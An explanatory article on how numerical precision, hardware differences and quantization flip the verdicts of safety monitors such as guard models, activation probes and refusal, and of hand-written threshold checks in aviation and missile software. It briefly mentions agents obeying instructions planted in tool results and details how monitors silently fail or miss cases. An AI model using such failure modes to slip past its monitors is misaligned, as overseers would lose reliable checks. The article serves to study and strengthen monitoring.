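# How numerical precision and quantization change the behaviour of runtime safety monitors

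## What is a runtime safety monitor, and where does precision enter it?

A runtime safety monitor is a check that runs alongside a system and decides, for each input or output, whether to allow it, flag it, refuse it or stop the system. The idea comes from dependability engineering, which deals with systems that must stay safe when a part fails. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic version, in which experts write down the properties a safe system must satisfy, and the monitor sits at a critical decision point and lets only safe states through. Neural networks make this difficult because nobody can write down, in pixel values or neuron activations, what a safe image of a runway looks like. Many newer monitors therefore learn from data which cases are dangerous or merely unfamiliar.

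A monitor, whether hand-written or learned, usually computes a number, the score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a cut-off, the threshold. Computers hold both in a limited number of bits and round whatever does not fit. Developers tend to design and test a monitor in one number format on one machine. Operators then run it in a lower-precision format, on other hardware, or in a batch with other requests. Any of these changes can move the score slightly. Most scores are too far from the threshold for this to change the verdict, but a score that crosses it produces a flip, which is a verdict that differs between two versions or runs of a monitor on the same input. The margin is the distance between a score and the value at which the verdict would change.

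### Five kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor is a threshold check that an engineer writes by hand. *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code* (Titolo, Moscato and Muñoz, 2020) uses one as a running example, taken from DAIDALUS, a NASA software library that helps unmanned aircraft keep clear of other traffic. The check takes the relative altitude s of two aircraft and their relative vertical speed v. It reports a conflict if the absolute value of s is at or below a fixed distance, or if the aircraft are converging and the time until they reach the same altitude, −s/v, is within a time threshold. *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs* (Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues, 2018) analyses a drone geofencing system that relies on a similar geometric check of whether a point lies inside a polygon.

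An out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the network's training data. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It assigned about 4,000 of them to some digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1, so raw confidence is a poor basis for an alarm. Following earlier work, they divide the network's outputs by a constant (3 in the example) before turning them into probabilities, which lowers the overconfident ones, and report an unfamiliar input whenever the largest probability falls below 0.6. This rule removed a large part of the clothing and kept the performance on digits. Here a low score triggers the alarm, whereas in most monitors below a high score does. Dario and colleagues point out that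 a network may cope with some unfamiliar inputs and fail on ordinary ones, and they put monitors that target the failures themselves in a separate class.

Guard models are separate models that classify a language model's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a recent one that reads a response as the language model produces it. At every token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the response so far is unsafe. The stream stops if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two in a row score at least 0.70. The first rule catches short harmful answers, which end before much evidence can build up, and the second catches a slow drift into harmful detail. Once either rule is triggered, the verdict stands for the rest of the response. A rounding error that lifts a single token's score to 0.975 is therefore enough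 to stop the response.

An activation probe takes much less compute than running a second language model over all traffic, because it reads numbers that the monitored model has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed probes that Google now runs in production. The simplest design multiplies the activation vector at each token by a learned weight vector, averages the results over the prompt, converts the average to a value between 0 and 1, and compares that value with a threshold. Kramár and colleagues also tried a cascade with two thresholds. The probe classifies prompts that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model classifies the rest, about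 8% of the total in one configuration.

The last kind of monitor is the language model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for arson techniques. Refusal has no explicit threshold. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and, in the simplest way of running it, emits the highest-scoring token. A refusal begins when a token that opens a refusal outscores every token that would open an answer. The margin is the gap between that token's score and the highest score among the answer-opening tokens, and operators cannot adjust it as they would a threshold. Kramár and colleagues say they add monitors on top of refusal training because it is weak against determined attackers.

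### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Two rates describe how a monitor performs at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The model card for Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, reports a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11% for English responses. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) presents a guard for Bangla prompts that refuses at an unsafe score of 0.43 in the paper's experiments, with a second setting of 0.35 for operators who want higher recall and will accept more false positives.

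A false-positive rate also depends on whether one counts checks or tasks. If a monitor checks a harmless task ten times, and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the task has a 40% chance of setting off at least one (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*).

Researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

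AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a harmful case and S⁻ that of a harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. No threshold appears in the formula, which makes AUROC convenient for comparing monitors and a poor guide to what a deployed one will do. Gao tested a probe on an AI agent that had just read a tool result containing planted instructions. The probe had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. Its AUROC was 0.922, yet at the threshold that Gao had fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so at least once. (Gao had set 40 such cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so the zero is a warning more than an estimate.)

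AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can stay the same even when converting a monitor to a lower-precision format changes which cases raise an alarm. Suppose the conversion adds exactly 0.1 to every score. The ranking and AUROC don't change, but every harmless case that scored less than 0.1 below the threshold now raises an alarm. Coarse formats also have fewer representable values, so more scores tie with each other, which is where AUROC's half-credit term applies, and more scores equal the threshold. Whether a score equal to the threshold raises an alarm depends on whether the code says "greater than", as in Kramár and colleagues' probe, or "at least", as in HaloGuard.

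### How a computer stores a score

Most monitors compute in floating point, which is scientific notation in base two. Each number has a sign, an exponent that places it on a scale of powers of two, and a significand that holds its digits. An ordinary number has the value

x = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × 1.fraction

where the bias is a constant that lets the stored exponent stand for negative powers. The leading 1 of the significand is implicit, so it costs no storage; a format with 10 fraction bits has 11 significand bits. The weight 0.137, for instance, is 1.096 × 2⁻³, and the format has to round the 1.096.

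Exponent bits determine how large and how small a number can get. Significand bits determine the unit roundoff, u = 2⁻ᵖ for p significand bits, which is the largest relative error that rounding to the nearest value can introduce. *Half precision wave simulation* (2023) summarises the IEEE floating-point standard as requiring each basic operation to behave as if it first computed the exact result and then rounded it once. A single addition or multiplication of ordinary numbers therefore has a relative error of at most u, but a network's score is the result of millions of these operations.

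| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Unit roundoff | Largest value | 0.137 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 (single precision) | 8 | 23 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 0.00000006 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.1369999945 |
| fp16 (half precision) | 5 | 10 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.0005 | 65,504 | 0.136963 |
| bf16 ("brain" float) | 8 | 7 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.004 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.136719 |
| FP8 (E4M3 variant) | 4 | 3 | 2⁻⁴ ≈ 0.06 | 448 | 0.140625 |

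Of the two 16-bit formats, fp16 has eight times finer precision than bf16, while bf16 keeps the full range of fp32. Either choice can hurt a monitor. For example, HaloGuard uses a threshold of 0.975. If it stored its probabilities in bf16, the representable values between 0.5 and 1 would be 1/256 apart, and the two nearest the threshold would be 0.9727 and 0.9766. A token with an exact probability of 0.9748 should pass, but it would round up to 0.9766 and stop the response.

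Fp16 fails more crudely, by running out of range. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran Google's Gemma-3-4B model in fp16, and its activations overflowed. At three of the four depths recorded, every value was NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point code for an undefined result. Any "greater than" comparison with NaN is false, so a probe that raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold would never have raised one, and no error message would have appeared.

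Below 16 bits, hardware makers offer FP8 (the last row of the table) and 4-bit formats such as NVIDIA's NVFP4. An NVFP4 number has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so it can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To make so few values usable, NVFP4 uses a shared FP8 scale for each block of 16 numbers and a further fp32 scale for the whole array.

A computation rarely runs entirely in one format, because matrix hardware mixes formats. In *BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX*, Cui and Liu (2026) program Intel matrix units that take bf16 inputs and add up the products in fp32. A model "in bf16" may therefore do its long sums in fp32 and round the results to bf16 between layers.

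### Why the order of addition matters

In floating point, unlike in exact arithmetic, a sum can depend on the order of its terms, because the machine rounds after every step. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that precision also matters, using the expression 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, the 64-bit format with 53 significand bits. Single-precision numbers just above 2²⁴ are 2 apart, so 2²⁴ + 1 falls halfway between two of them and rounds down to 2²⁴. Subtracting 2²⁴ then gives 0. Double precision can represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. Single precision also gives the correct answer if the subtraction comes first, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ is exactly 0 and adding 1 gives 1.

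Floating-point addition is not associative, which means that the result can depend on how the terms are grouped. Each layer of a neural network consists largely of long sums of products, and the software and the chip determine the grouping. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the same two four-element fp16 vectors on two NVIDIA graphics processors, an A100 and an L40S. The exact answer is 0.002. The A100 returned 0.0020, and the L40S returned 0. They built the vectors to provoke the difference, with terms of 65,504 and −65,504 that cancel, and ordinary network values produce much smaller discrepancies. The example still shows that two correctly functioning chips can compute different sums, and therefore different scores, from the same inputs.

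### How quantization works

Quantization stores or computes a network's numbers with fewer bits, usually as small integers that share a scale. The motive is mostly memory. A guard model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and a little over 4 at 4 bits, which can decide whether it fits on the device at all. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, set out the standard mapping from a number X to an integer q. With rounding to the nearest integer it is

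q = clip(round(X / S) + Z, q_min, q_max)

S is the scale, the size of one integer step. Z is an offset that shifts the range when the values are not centred on zero. The clip replaces any result outside the available integer range with the nearest integer in that range. To convert q back to the original scale, the software computes S × (q − Z).

We can use the weight 0.137 again, with Z = 0. At 8 bits, with a scale of 0.02, the division gives 6.85, the software stores 7, and the weight reads back as 7 × 0.02 = 0.14. At 4 bits, with a scale of 1/7, the division gives 0.959, the software stores 1, and the weight reads back as 0.143. The errors are 0.003 and 0.006. The 4-bit error is this small only because 0.137 happens to lie close to one of the few 4-bit values. The worst rounding error is half a step, which is 0.01 for the 8-bit scale and 0.071 for the 4-bit scale. At 4 bits, a weight of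 0.06 becomes 0 and drops out of the computation. The 8-bit version stores 0.06 exactly and also covers a wider range, from −2.54 to 2.54, compared with −1 to 1 for the 4-bit version.

Integer steps are the same size everywhere, so small weights lose proportionally more to rounding than they would in a floating-point format, which keeps the error roughly proportional to the number. The largest value in a group sets the scale, so one outlier can make the steps coarser for the whole group. Practical schemes therefore give each row, or each block of a few dozen weights, its own scale.

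Several methods and file types recur in the experiments on monitors:

- GPTQ quantizes a finished network layer by layer and, after rounding some weights, adjusts the ones still to come so that the layer's output on sample data changes as little as possible.
- AWQ uses sample data to find the weights that multiply the largest activations, and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less.
- GGUF builds are model files for llama.cpp, a program popular for running models on personal computers, and typically store weights in small blocks with their own scales, in versions from about 2 to 8 bits.
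- Quantization-aware training imitates the rounding while the network is still learning, so that the weights settle on values that tolerate it.
- Key-value-cache quantization leaves the weights alone and compresses the stored results for earlier tokens, which a language model consults each time it produces a new one.

GPTQ and AWQ are post-training quantization methods, which quantize a trained network without retraining it. Both normally quantize only the weights and leave the activations at 16 bits. Other schemes also quantize the activations, which directly affects a probe because activations are its input.

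### Three changes to keep apart

"The monitor runs at lower precision" can describe three different events.

Precision can enter when someone quantizes the monitor itself. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a guard model that Meta pruned and compressed to 4 bits so that it could run on phones. The text to classify stays the same, so any change in the verdict comes from the monitor's own arithmetic.

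In another case, someone quantizes the monitored model and leaves the monitor unchanged. A probe keeps its weights and threshold but reads activations from a network slightly different from the one it was trained on. A guard model runs at the same precision as before, but it may have to judge different responses because the compressed model may write them differently. When the safeguard is a trained refusal, the model is its own monitor, so quantizing the model also quantizes the monitor.

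Numerical results can also change without quantization, when only the hardware or the batch changes. The weights are identical, but the sums run in a different order. Khatri's experiments come close to isolating this case, since they leave out quantized weights and vary the batch size and the model's floating-point format. Operators may not know when such a change happens, because a server can regroup requests from one moment to the next.

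## Why does a small numerical error change some verdicts and not others?

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when its score s exceeds the threshold t. After conversion to a lower-precision format, the monitor compares s + e with t, where e is the numerical error. The verdict therefore changes only if the error moves the score towards the threshold and is larger than the margin |s − t|. An error of +0.3 triggers an alarm for a case that scored 0.2 below the threshold, but not for one that scored 0.4 below it. An error of −0.3 changes neither verdict, because it moves both scores further below the threshold.

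The same condition applies to a model's own refusals. In that case, e is the difference between the error in the best refusal token's score and the error in the best answering token's score, so an error that raises both scores equally has no effect.

An engineer who can put a ceiling on the error can rule out flips for every case with a larger margin. For quantized neural networks, researchers more often treat the error as random. If e follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, whatever the margin, then

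P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a margin of 0.5 and σ = 0.25, the threshold is two standard deviations away, and the verdict flips with probability Φ(−2), or 2.3%. At a margin of 0.25 the probability is 16%, and at 0.75 it is 0.13%. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) applies the same model to refusals.

A monitor's overall flip rate is the average of this probability over its traffic. When σ is small compared with the spread of the scores, the average is close to

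flip rate ≈ f(0) × E|e|

where f(0) is the density of cases right at the threshold and E|e| is the average size of the error, about 0.8σ for a bell curve. Doubling the error doubles the flips, and so does doubling the number of cases near the threshold. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives the corresponding relation for the token that a language model ranks first.

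Measurements on language models suggest that the margin, here the gap between the two top-ranked tokens, matters more than the size of the individual error. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares bf16 with fp16, so the token changes it reports occur without quantization. Switching formats moved the margin by about as much when the top token changed as when it stayed the same. However, the margin averaged 0.015 when the token changed and 3.93 when it did not.

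### Tests on reward models and judges

The most direct test of the formula comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training or selection can favour the better one. Reward models are not safety monitors, but comparing two answers has the same structure as a monitor's verdict. The margin is the difference between the two scores, and the verdict flips when that difference changes sign. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) converted eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from bf16 to 4 bits, using up to four methods on each for a total of 30 combinations of model and method. For each combination, they measured σ as the standard deviation of the change in the margin and compared the formula's predictions with the actual flips.

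Between 88.9% and 100% of the flips, depending on the combination, had a full-precision margin below 2σ. The formula gives about 98% if margins are evenly spread near zero. When Shewale and colleagues converted an 8-billion-parameter model to NF4 (a 4-bit format with values spaced to suit the typical distribution of weights), only 7% of the comparisons lay within 2σ, and all the flips were among them. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, 25% of the comparisons lay within 2σ. Smaller models had more noise relative to the spread of their margins, so more of their decisions were close enough for the noise to flip. If the same holds for guard models, quantization will most affect those small enough to run on a phone.

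The formula overestimated the number of flips in all 30 combinations, even when Shewale and colleagues estimated σ on half of the comparisons and predicted the other half. For the smallest model in NF4, it predicted a flip rate of 11.8%, but they observed 7.5%. They don't explain the gap, but the shape of the error distribution may account for part of it. The errors that remained after they fitted a straight line to the margins had heavier tails than a bell curve, which means that for the same σ, most errors are smaller and a few are very large.

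A language model used as a judge reads two answers and names the better one, "A" or "B", and its margin is the difference between the scores of those two tokens. For these judges, the formula underestimated flips, which is the more dangerous error, in two of the six combinations that Shewale and colleagues tried. One underestimate was slight. The other was for a 3-billion-parameter judge with weights rounded to 4 bits, where the formula predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would flip and 37.6% did. Judges also flipped at margins of three to five σ, where a bell curve allows almost no flips. A guard model that gives its verdict by generating the word "safe" or "unsafe" works much like a judge, so the 30 results from reward models are weak reassurance about it.

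Ranking cases by margin is enough to predict which reward-model verdicts will flip, because dividing every margin by the same σ leaves the ranking unchanged. On RewardBench, a standard set of 2,985 answer pairs, this ranking separated flips from non-flips with an AUROC of 0.927. For predicting how many verdicts will flip, counting flips in a sample of 200 comparisons was more accurate than the formula, with an average error of 1.0 percentage point on the remaining comparisons, compared with 2.4 for the formula. The formula did better when the test data came from a different source. On a set of deliberately misleading answers, the flip rate counted on RewardBench was off by 3.4 points and the formula by 0.6. A logistic curve fitted to the margins did about as well as the formula overall, so the advantage comes mostly from knowing the margins rather than from using a bell curve.

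### Noise, shift and shrinkage

The formula assumes that errors average out to zero. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, looked at whether they do in Laya, a 421-million-parameter network that reads a text, a question and a list of options and gives each option a probability. The job resembles a safety classifier's, though the questions concerned matters such as customer sentiment and the routing of support tickets. The margin here is the log-probability of the option that the full-precision model preferred, minus that of the best alternative. Khan and Tiwari rounded the weights to fewer and fewer bits and fitted a straight line to the margins of 1,494 synthetic items:

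margin after = slope × margin before + offset + noise

| Weights | Slope | Offset | σ of the noise | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| 6-bit | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
| 5-bit | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 2.9% |
| 4-bit | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% |
| 3-bit | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% |

Removing a bit roughly doubles the rounding step, and from 6 bits down, each bit removed increased the noise by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. At 4 and 3 bits, the margins also shifted clearly downward. The study capped margins at about 9.2, which hides some upward errors and may exaggerate this shift. The fitted line predicted the flip rate on items not used to fit it, with a typical error of 1.3 percentage points or less.

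The number of changed decisions depends not only on bit width but also on how many weights share a scale and which parts of the model are quantized. The 4-bit conversion in the table above used a separate scale for each group of 32 weights. With a single scale for each weight matrix, 4-bit rounding changed 76% of Laya's decisions. An 8-bit conversion that also quantized the activations changed 30%, nearly all because of one type of layer. When Khan and Tiwari left that type of layer in fp32, the figure fell to 2.9%.

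Studies disagree about whether quantization shrinks margins in proportion. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed in August 2026, for 16 language models, that it roughly does, with a slope usually below one. Laya's slope in the table stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, so Khan and Tiwari conclude that its margins shift but do not shrink. When Shewale and colleagues rounded reward models to 4 bits, margins shrank by about 40% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and by 5% or less in the 8-billion-parameter one. Even so, adding a slope and an offset to the formula improved its predictions in only 17 of their 30 combinations. *HiFA4* (2026), which quantizes a language model's attention computation to 4 bits, finds smaller margins even on questions that every version answered correctly. Proportional shrinkage therefore seems to depend on the model and method, so an operator would have to measure it each time.

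Part of the downward shift may come from comparing a winner with its strongest rival. Random errors tend to raise the highest of several rival scores, even if each error has mean zero. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding*, offer this explanation for language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens. The explanation does not apply to a monitor that compares one score with a fixed threshold. A systematic shift in that monitor's score must have another cause, and could go in either direction.

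Proportional shrinkage alone cannot flip a choice between options, because multiplying a margin by 0.7 doesn't change its sign. It also barely changes a margin that is already near zero, which fits Felicio's finding that compression lowered 50.4% of the margins in close decisions and raised the rest.

A verdict that depends on a fixed probability threshold is more sensitive to numerical error than one that depends only on which option scores highest. Xu and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which fill in the blanks of a response in any order and write a token once its confidence reaches 0.9. With two candidate tokens, that requires a lead of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 in the raw scores. One quantization method shrank the leads by 26%, so a token needed a full-precision lead of 2.2/0.74 = 3.0 to pass, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.95. The quantized model therefore held back tokens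 that the original would have written, even though both models chose the same token in 97.9% of those cases. Hypothetically, the same shrinkage in HaloGuard would raise its effective alarm threshold from 0.975 to 0.993, and it would miss every response that the full-precision model scored between those values.

The flip rate also depends on how confident the model is on the inputs it receives. Khan and Tiwari tested Laya on 800 questions from public benchmarks that were unlike its training data. Its median margin was 0.7, compared with 5.7 on familiar kinds of item, and the same 4-bit weights changed 21.4% of its answers, compared with 4.3%. An operator who measures flips only on data like the training set could severely underestimate the flip rate on the unfamiliar traffic that many monitors exist to catch.

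### Why accuracy hides flips

Counting flips became a standard check on compressed language models after *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, by Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024). They defined a flip as an answer that changes from correct to incorrect or the other way round, and left out changes from one wrong answer to another. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the 16-bit model, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The two measures come apart because

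change in accuracy = (gained − lost) / total
flip rate = (gained + lost) / total

where "gained" counts answers that became correct and "lost" counts answers that became incorrect. If the two are equal, accuracy does not move at all.

Quantization can turn nearly as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, even though a good model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and a changed wrong answer on a four-option question has only about a one-in-three chance of becoming right. Dutta and colleagues explained this by the margin between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Its wrong answers were therefore easier to change, and one 4-bit method changed 13.2% of them, compared with 5.0% of its right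 answers. The changed wrong answers also became right somewhat more often than chance would predict.

When a monitor can only allow or flag, any wrong verdict that flips becomes right, so gains come even more easily. The reward-model comparisons also have only two possible outcomes. One model with a billion parameters scored 88.41% on RewardBench in bf16 and 88.38% in NF4, but Shewale and colleagues counted 60 verdicts that had become wrong and 59 that had become right, together 4% of the total. *Chinese Decision* (2026) reports the same pattern in a much larger sample of 307,900 decisions. Moving to 8 bits changed accuracy by at most 0.018 points in three models, while 948 to 1,240 answers changed correctness in each direction.

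Other aggregate scores can hide flips in the same way. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* covers 50 quantized models and finds that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Uncertain responses changed 3 to 11 times as often as confident ones. After intervening on the models with further training, the researchers concluded that uncertainty causes the flips.

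Quantization can make some verdicts wrong and others right, and these changes need not cancel out. When Shewale and colleagues rounded their smallest reward model to 4 bits, 258 verdicts became wrong and 110 became right, and accuracy fell by 5 points. They also gave reward models 1,260 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong ones that a language model had written to be persuasive. On these problems, plain 4-bit rounding made 146 verdicts wrong and 54 right across four models. In a second family of models, NF4, another 4-bit format, made 13 verdicts wrong and 41 right, so it is hard to predict from the method alone whether quantization will do more harm than good.

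The same experiment suggests what an attacker could gain from a monitor's quantization. Persuasive wrong solutions narrow the margin, so the noise can change more verdicts. But when the researchers made the solutions even more persuasive, quantization had less effect because the full-precision models now got those comparisons wrong too.

### Shift and noise at a threshold

An invented example shows how differently a systematic shift and random noise affect a monitor. Suppose that harmless cases have scores with mean 0 and harmful cases have scores with mean 3, both in a bell curve with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 gives a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 75%. Four versions of the monitor then perform as follows:

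| Change to the scores | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75.0% | 0.983 |
| Every score falls by 0.3 | 0.43% | 64.6% | 0.983 |
| Every score rises by 0.3 | 2.1% | 83.5% | 0.983 |
| Random noise with σ = 0.3 | 1.3% | 74.1% | 0.979 |

With the downward shift, the monitor misses 354 of every thousand harmful cases instead of 250. AUROC stays the same, and accuracy can even improve. If one case in a thousand is harmful, accuracy rises from 99.0% to 99.5%, because the shift removes far more false alarms than it adds missed cases. The upward shift catches more harmful cases but doubles the false alarms, which could overwhelm reviewers.

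Random noise of the same size barely changes recall or the false alarm rate, but it changes many individual verdicts. Of a thousand harmful cases, the noisy monitor misses about 42 that the original caught and catches about 33 that the original missed. Recall falls slightly because more harmful cases lie just above the threshold than just below it, so noise pushes more of them below it than above it. Among harmless cases, more lie just below the threshold, so false alarms rise. For someone who needs the same input to get the same verdict every time, such as an auditor who reruns a disputed decision, about 75 changed verdicts per thousand harmful cases may matter more than a one-point drop in recall.

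An operator can fully correct the downward shift by lowering the threshold by 0.3, to 2.026, but no change to the threshold can fully correct the noise. With noise, raising the threshold to 2.429 brings the false-positive rate back to 1% but reduces recall to 70.8%. To regain the lost recall, the operator needs a more precise conversion or a fuller model to recheck cases near the threshold.

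## When does rounding break a hand-written threshold check?

Like any other monitor, a hand-written check can flip when its margin is smaller than the rounding error. Suppose a robot may drive on only while it is more than 0.3 metres from a wall, and its program finds the distance by adding two measurements, 0.1 and 0.2 metres. The condition is

distance − required distance > 0

In exact arithmetic the difference is 0, so the condition is false and the robot should stop. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. The difference is then about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is greater than zero, so the robot keeps driving.

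Titolo and colleagues call a condition like this an unstable test, meaning that it gives different results in floating-point and exact arithmetic for at least one input. For such an input, the rounding error may be tiny, but the program runs the wrong branch, and its output can be wrong by a large amount. In a 2020 paper, they bound the total error when this happens by the difference between the results of the two branches plus the ordinary rounding error. If one branch sets the robot's speed to 2 metres per second and the other sets it to 0, an error of 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres in the distance causes an error of 2 metres per second in the speed.

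### Replacing one condition with two stricter ones

Titolo and colleagues do not try to remove the rounding error. They calculate how large it can get, and rewrite the program so that it takes a branch only when the error could not have changed the choice. One of their examples comes from ACCoRD, a set of algorithms that help aircraft avoid each other. The function helps two aircraft in conflict choose compatible directions to turn. From their relative position (s_x, s_y) and relative velocity (v_x, v_y), it computes

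E = s_x × v_y − s_y × v_x

and returns 1 if E is positive, −1 if E is negative and 0 if E is zero.

The rewriting starts with a bound on the error in E. Each operation passes on the errors in its inputs and adds a new one, which is at most half the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers at the size of the result. If all four inputs lie between −100 and 100 and the program runs in double precision, the errors add up as follows:

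| Source of error | Largest contribution |
|---|---|
| Rounding the four inputs, each of which is then multiplied by up to 100 | 2.84 × 10⁻¹² |
| Rounding the two products, each up to 10,000 | 1.82 × 10⁻¹² |
| Rounding the final difference, up to 20,000 | 1.82 × 10⁻¹² |
| Total (ε) | 6.48 × 10⁻¹² |

The total agrees with the bound that Titolo and colleagues obtained from PRECiSA, a tool that does this calculation automatically and produces a proof of the result.

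The computed E is never more than ε away from the exact value, so if the computed E is above ε, the exact value is positive. The rewritten function returns 1 if E > ε, −1 if E < −ε, and a warning in all other cases. It never returns 0, because no computed value can show that the exact value is zero. For a two-branch condition E > 0, the program takes the "true" branch if E > ε, takes the "false" branch if E ≤ −ε, and otherwise gives a warning.

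Suppose the relative position is (3, 1) and the relative velocity is (0.3, 0.1). The exact value of E is 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.3 = 0. Double precision gives 0.30000000000000004 for the first product, so the original function returns 1 instead of 0. The rewritten function gives a warning. The rewritten function would return 1 if the computed E were 10⁻¹¹, which is above ε.

The same rule applies to conditions joined by "and" or "or". For example, "A and B" is certainly true only if both parts are certainly true, and certainly false if either part is certainly false. The 2018 method handled only comparisons with zero. The 2020 version turns a < b into a − b < 0 and includes the subtraction's rounding error in the bound. It also covers functions that call other functions, and a function gives a warning if any function it calls does.

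The bound holds only for the number format that the engineer specified. Repeating the calculation above for lower-precision formats gives much larger values:

| Format | ε for the same function and inputs |
|---|---|
| Double precision | 0.0000000000065 |
| Single precision | 0.0035 |
| fp16 | 28.5 |
| bf16 | 228 |

For two aircraft 50 units apart with a relative speed of 50, the bf16 version would give a warning whenever their relative velocity pointed within about 5 degrees of the line between them. If an engineer moved the function to bf16 but kept the double-precision ε, it would give few warnings and its guarantee would no longer hold.

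### What the proof covers and what it costs

Titolo and colleagues proved their method correct in PVS, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. They proved that if the rewritten program returns a result instead of a warning, the original program would have returned the same result and taken the same branches as in exact arithmetic. They also proved that the rewritten program gives a warning whenever rounding would have sent the original down the wrong branch.

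The 2020 toolchain extends the proof to C code. An engineer supplies a formula in real numbers, a choice of single or double precision and, if known, the ranges of the inputs. The tools then write the C program and prove that, unless it gives a warning, its result is within a stated distance of the formula's. The engineer doesn't have to write any part of the proof. For the time until two aircraft reach the same altitude, with a vertical separation of up to 1,000 and a vertical speed of 1 to 200, Titolo and colleagues obtained a maximum error of 7.35 × 10⁻¹³. However, the proof compares the program only with the formula, so if the formula leaves out a dangerous situation, the program will too.

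Some warnings are false, meaning that the original program would have chosen the right branch. They occur because ε is calculated for the rare case in which every rounding error is as large as possible and pushes in the same direction.

Titolo and colleagues studied how rounding affects PolyCARP, the NASA software behind the drone geofence. To decide whether a drone is inside a polygon, the program goes through the edges one at a time. It finds which quadrants the edge's two ends occupy as seen from the drone, and adds up how far the boundary winds around the drone. A wrong branch for one edge can change the total. This can happen even when the drone is far from the boundary, because rounding can put a distant corner in the wrong quadrant if that corner is almost exactly level with the drone.

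The researchers tested random points in the square surrounding a polygon, and the original and rewritten programs returned the same results. For points very close to an edge, the rewritten program always gave a warning. As the distance to the edge shrank, false warnings approached 50% of all warnings. The researchers do not report how often a drone would trigger false warnings on a normal flight.

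### The Patriot failure of 1991

The error bound also depends on the range of the inputs, which can include the system's running time. On 25 February 1991, an American Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The US General Accounting Office published its investigation of the failure in 1992 as *Patriot Missile Defense*.

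After the radar detected a possible missile, the software predicted where it would appear next and searched only a limited window around that position. If nothing appeared there, the software treated the detection as a false alarm. This is a threshold check on position, and the predicted position depended on the time.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To convert the count to seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The 24-bit register cut off the remaining digits, leaving a value too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, so the error had grown to

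100 × 60 × 60 × 10 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels at about 1,700 metres per second, so it covers more than half a kilometre in that time. The software searched the wrong part of the sky and the battery did not fire.

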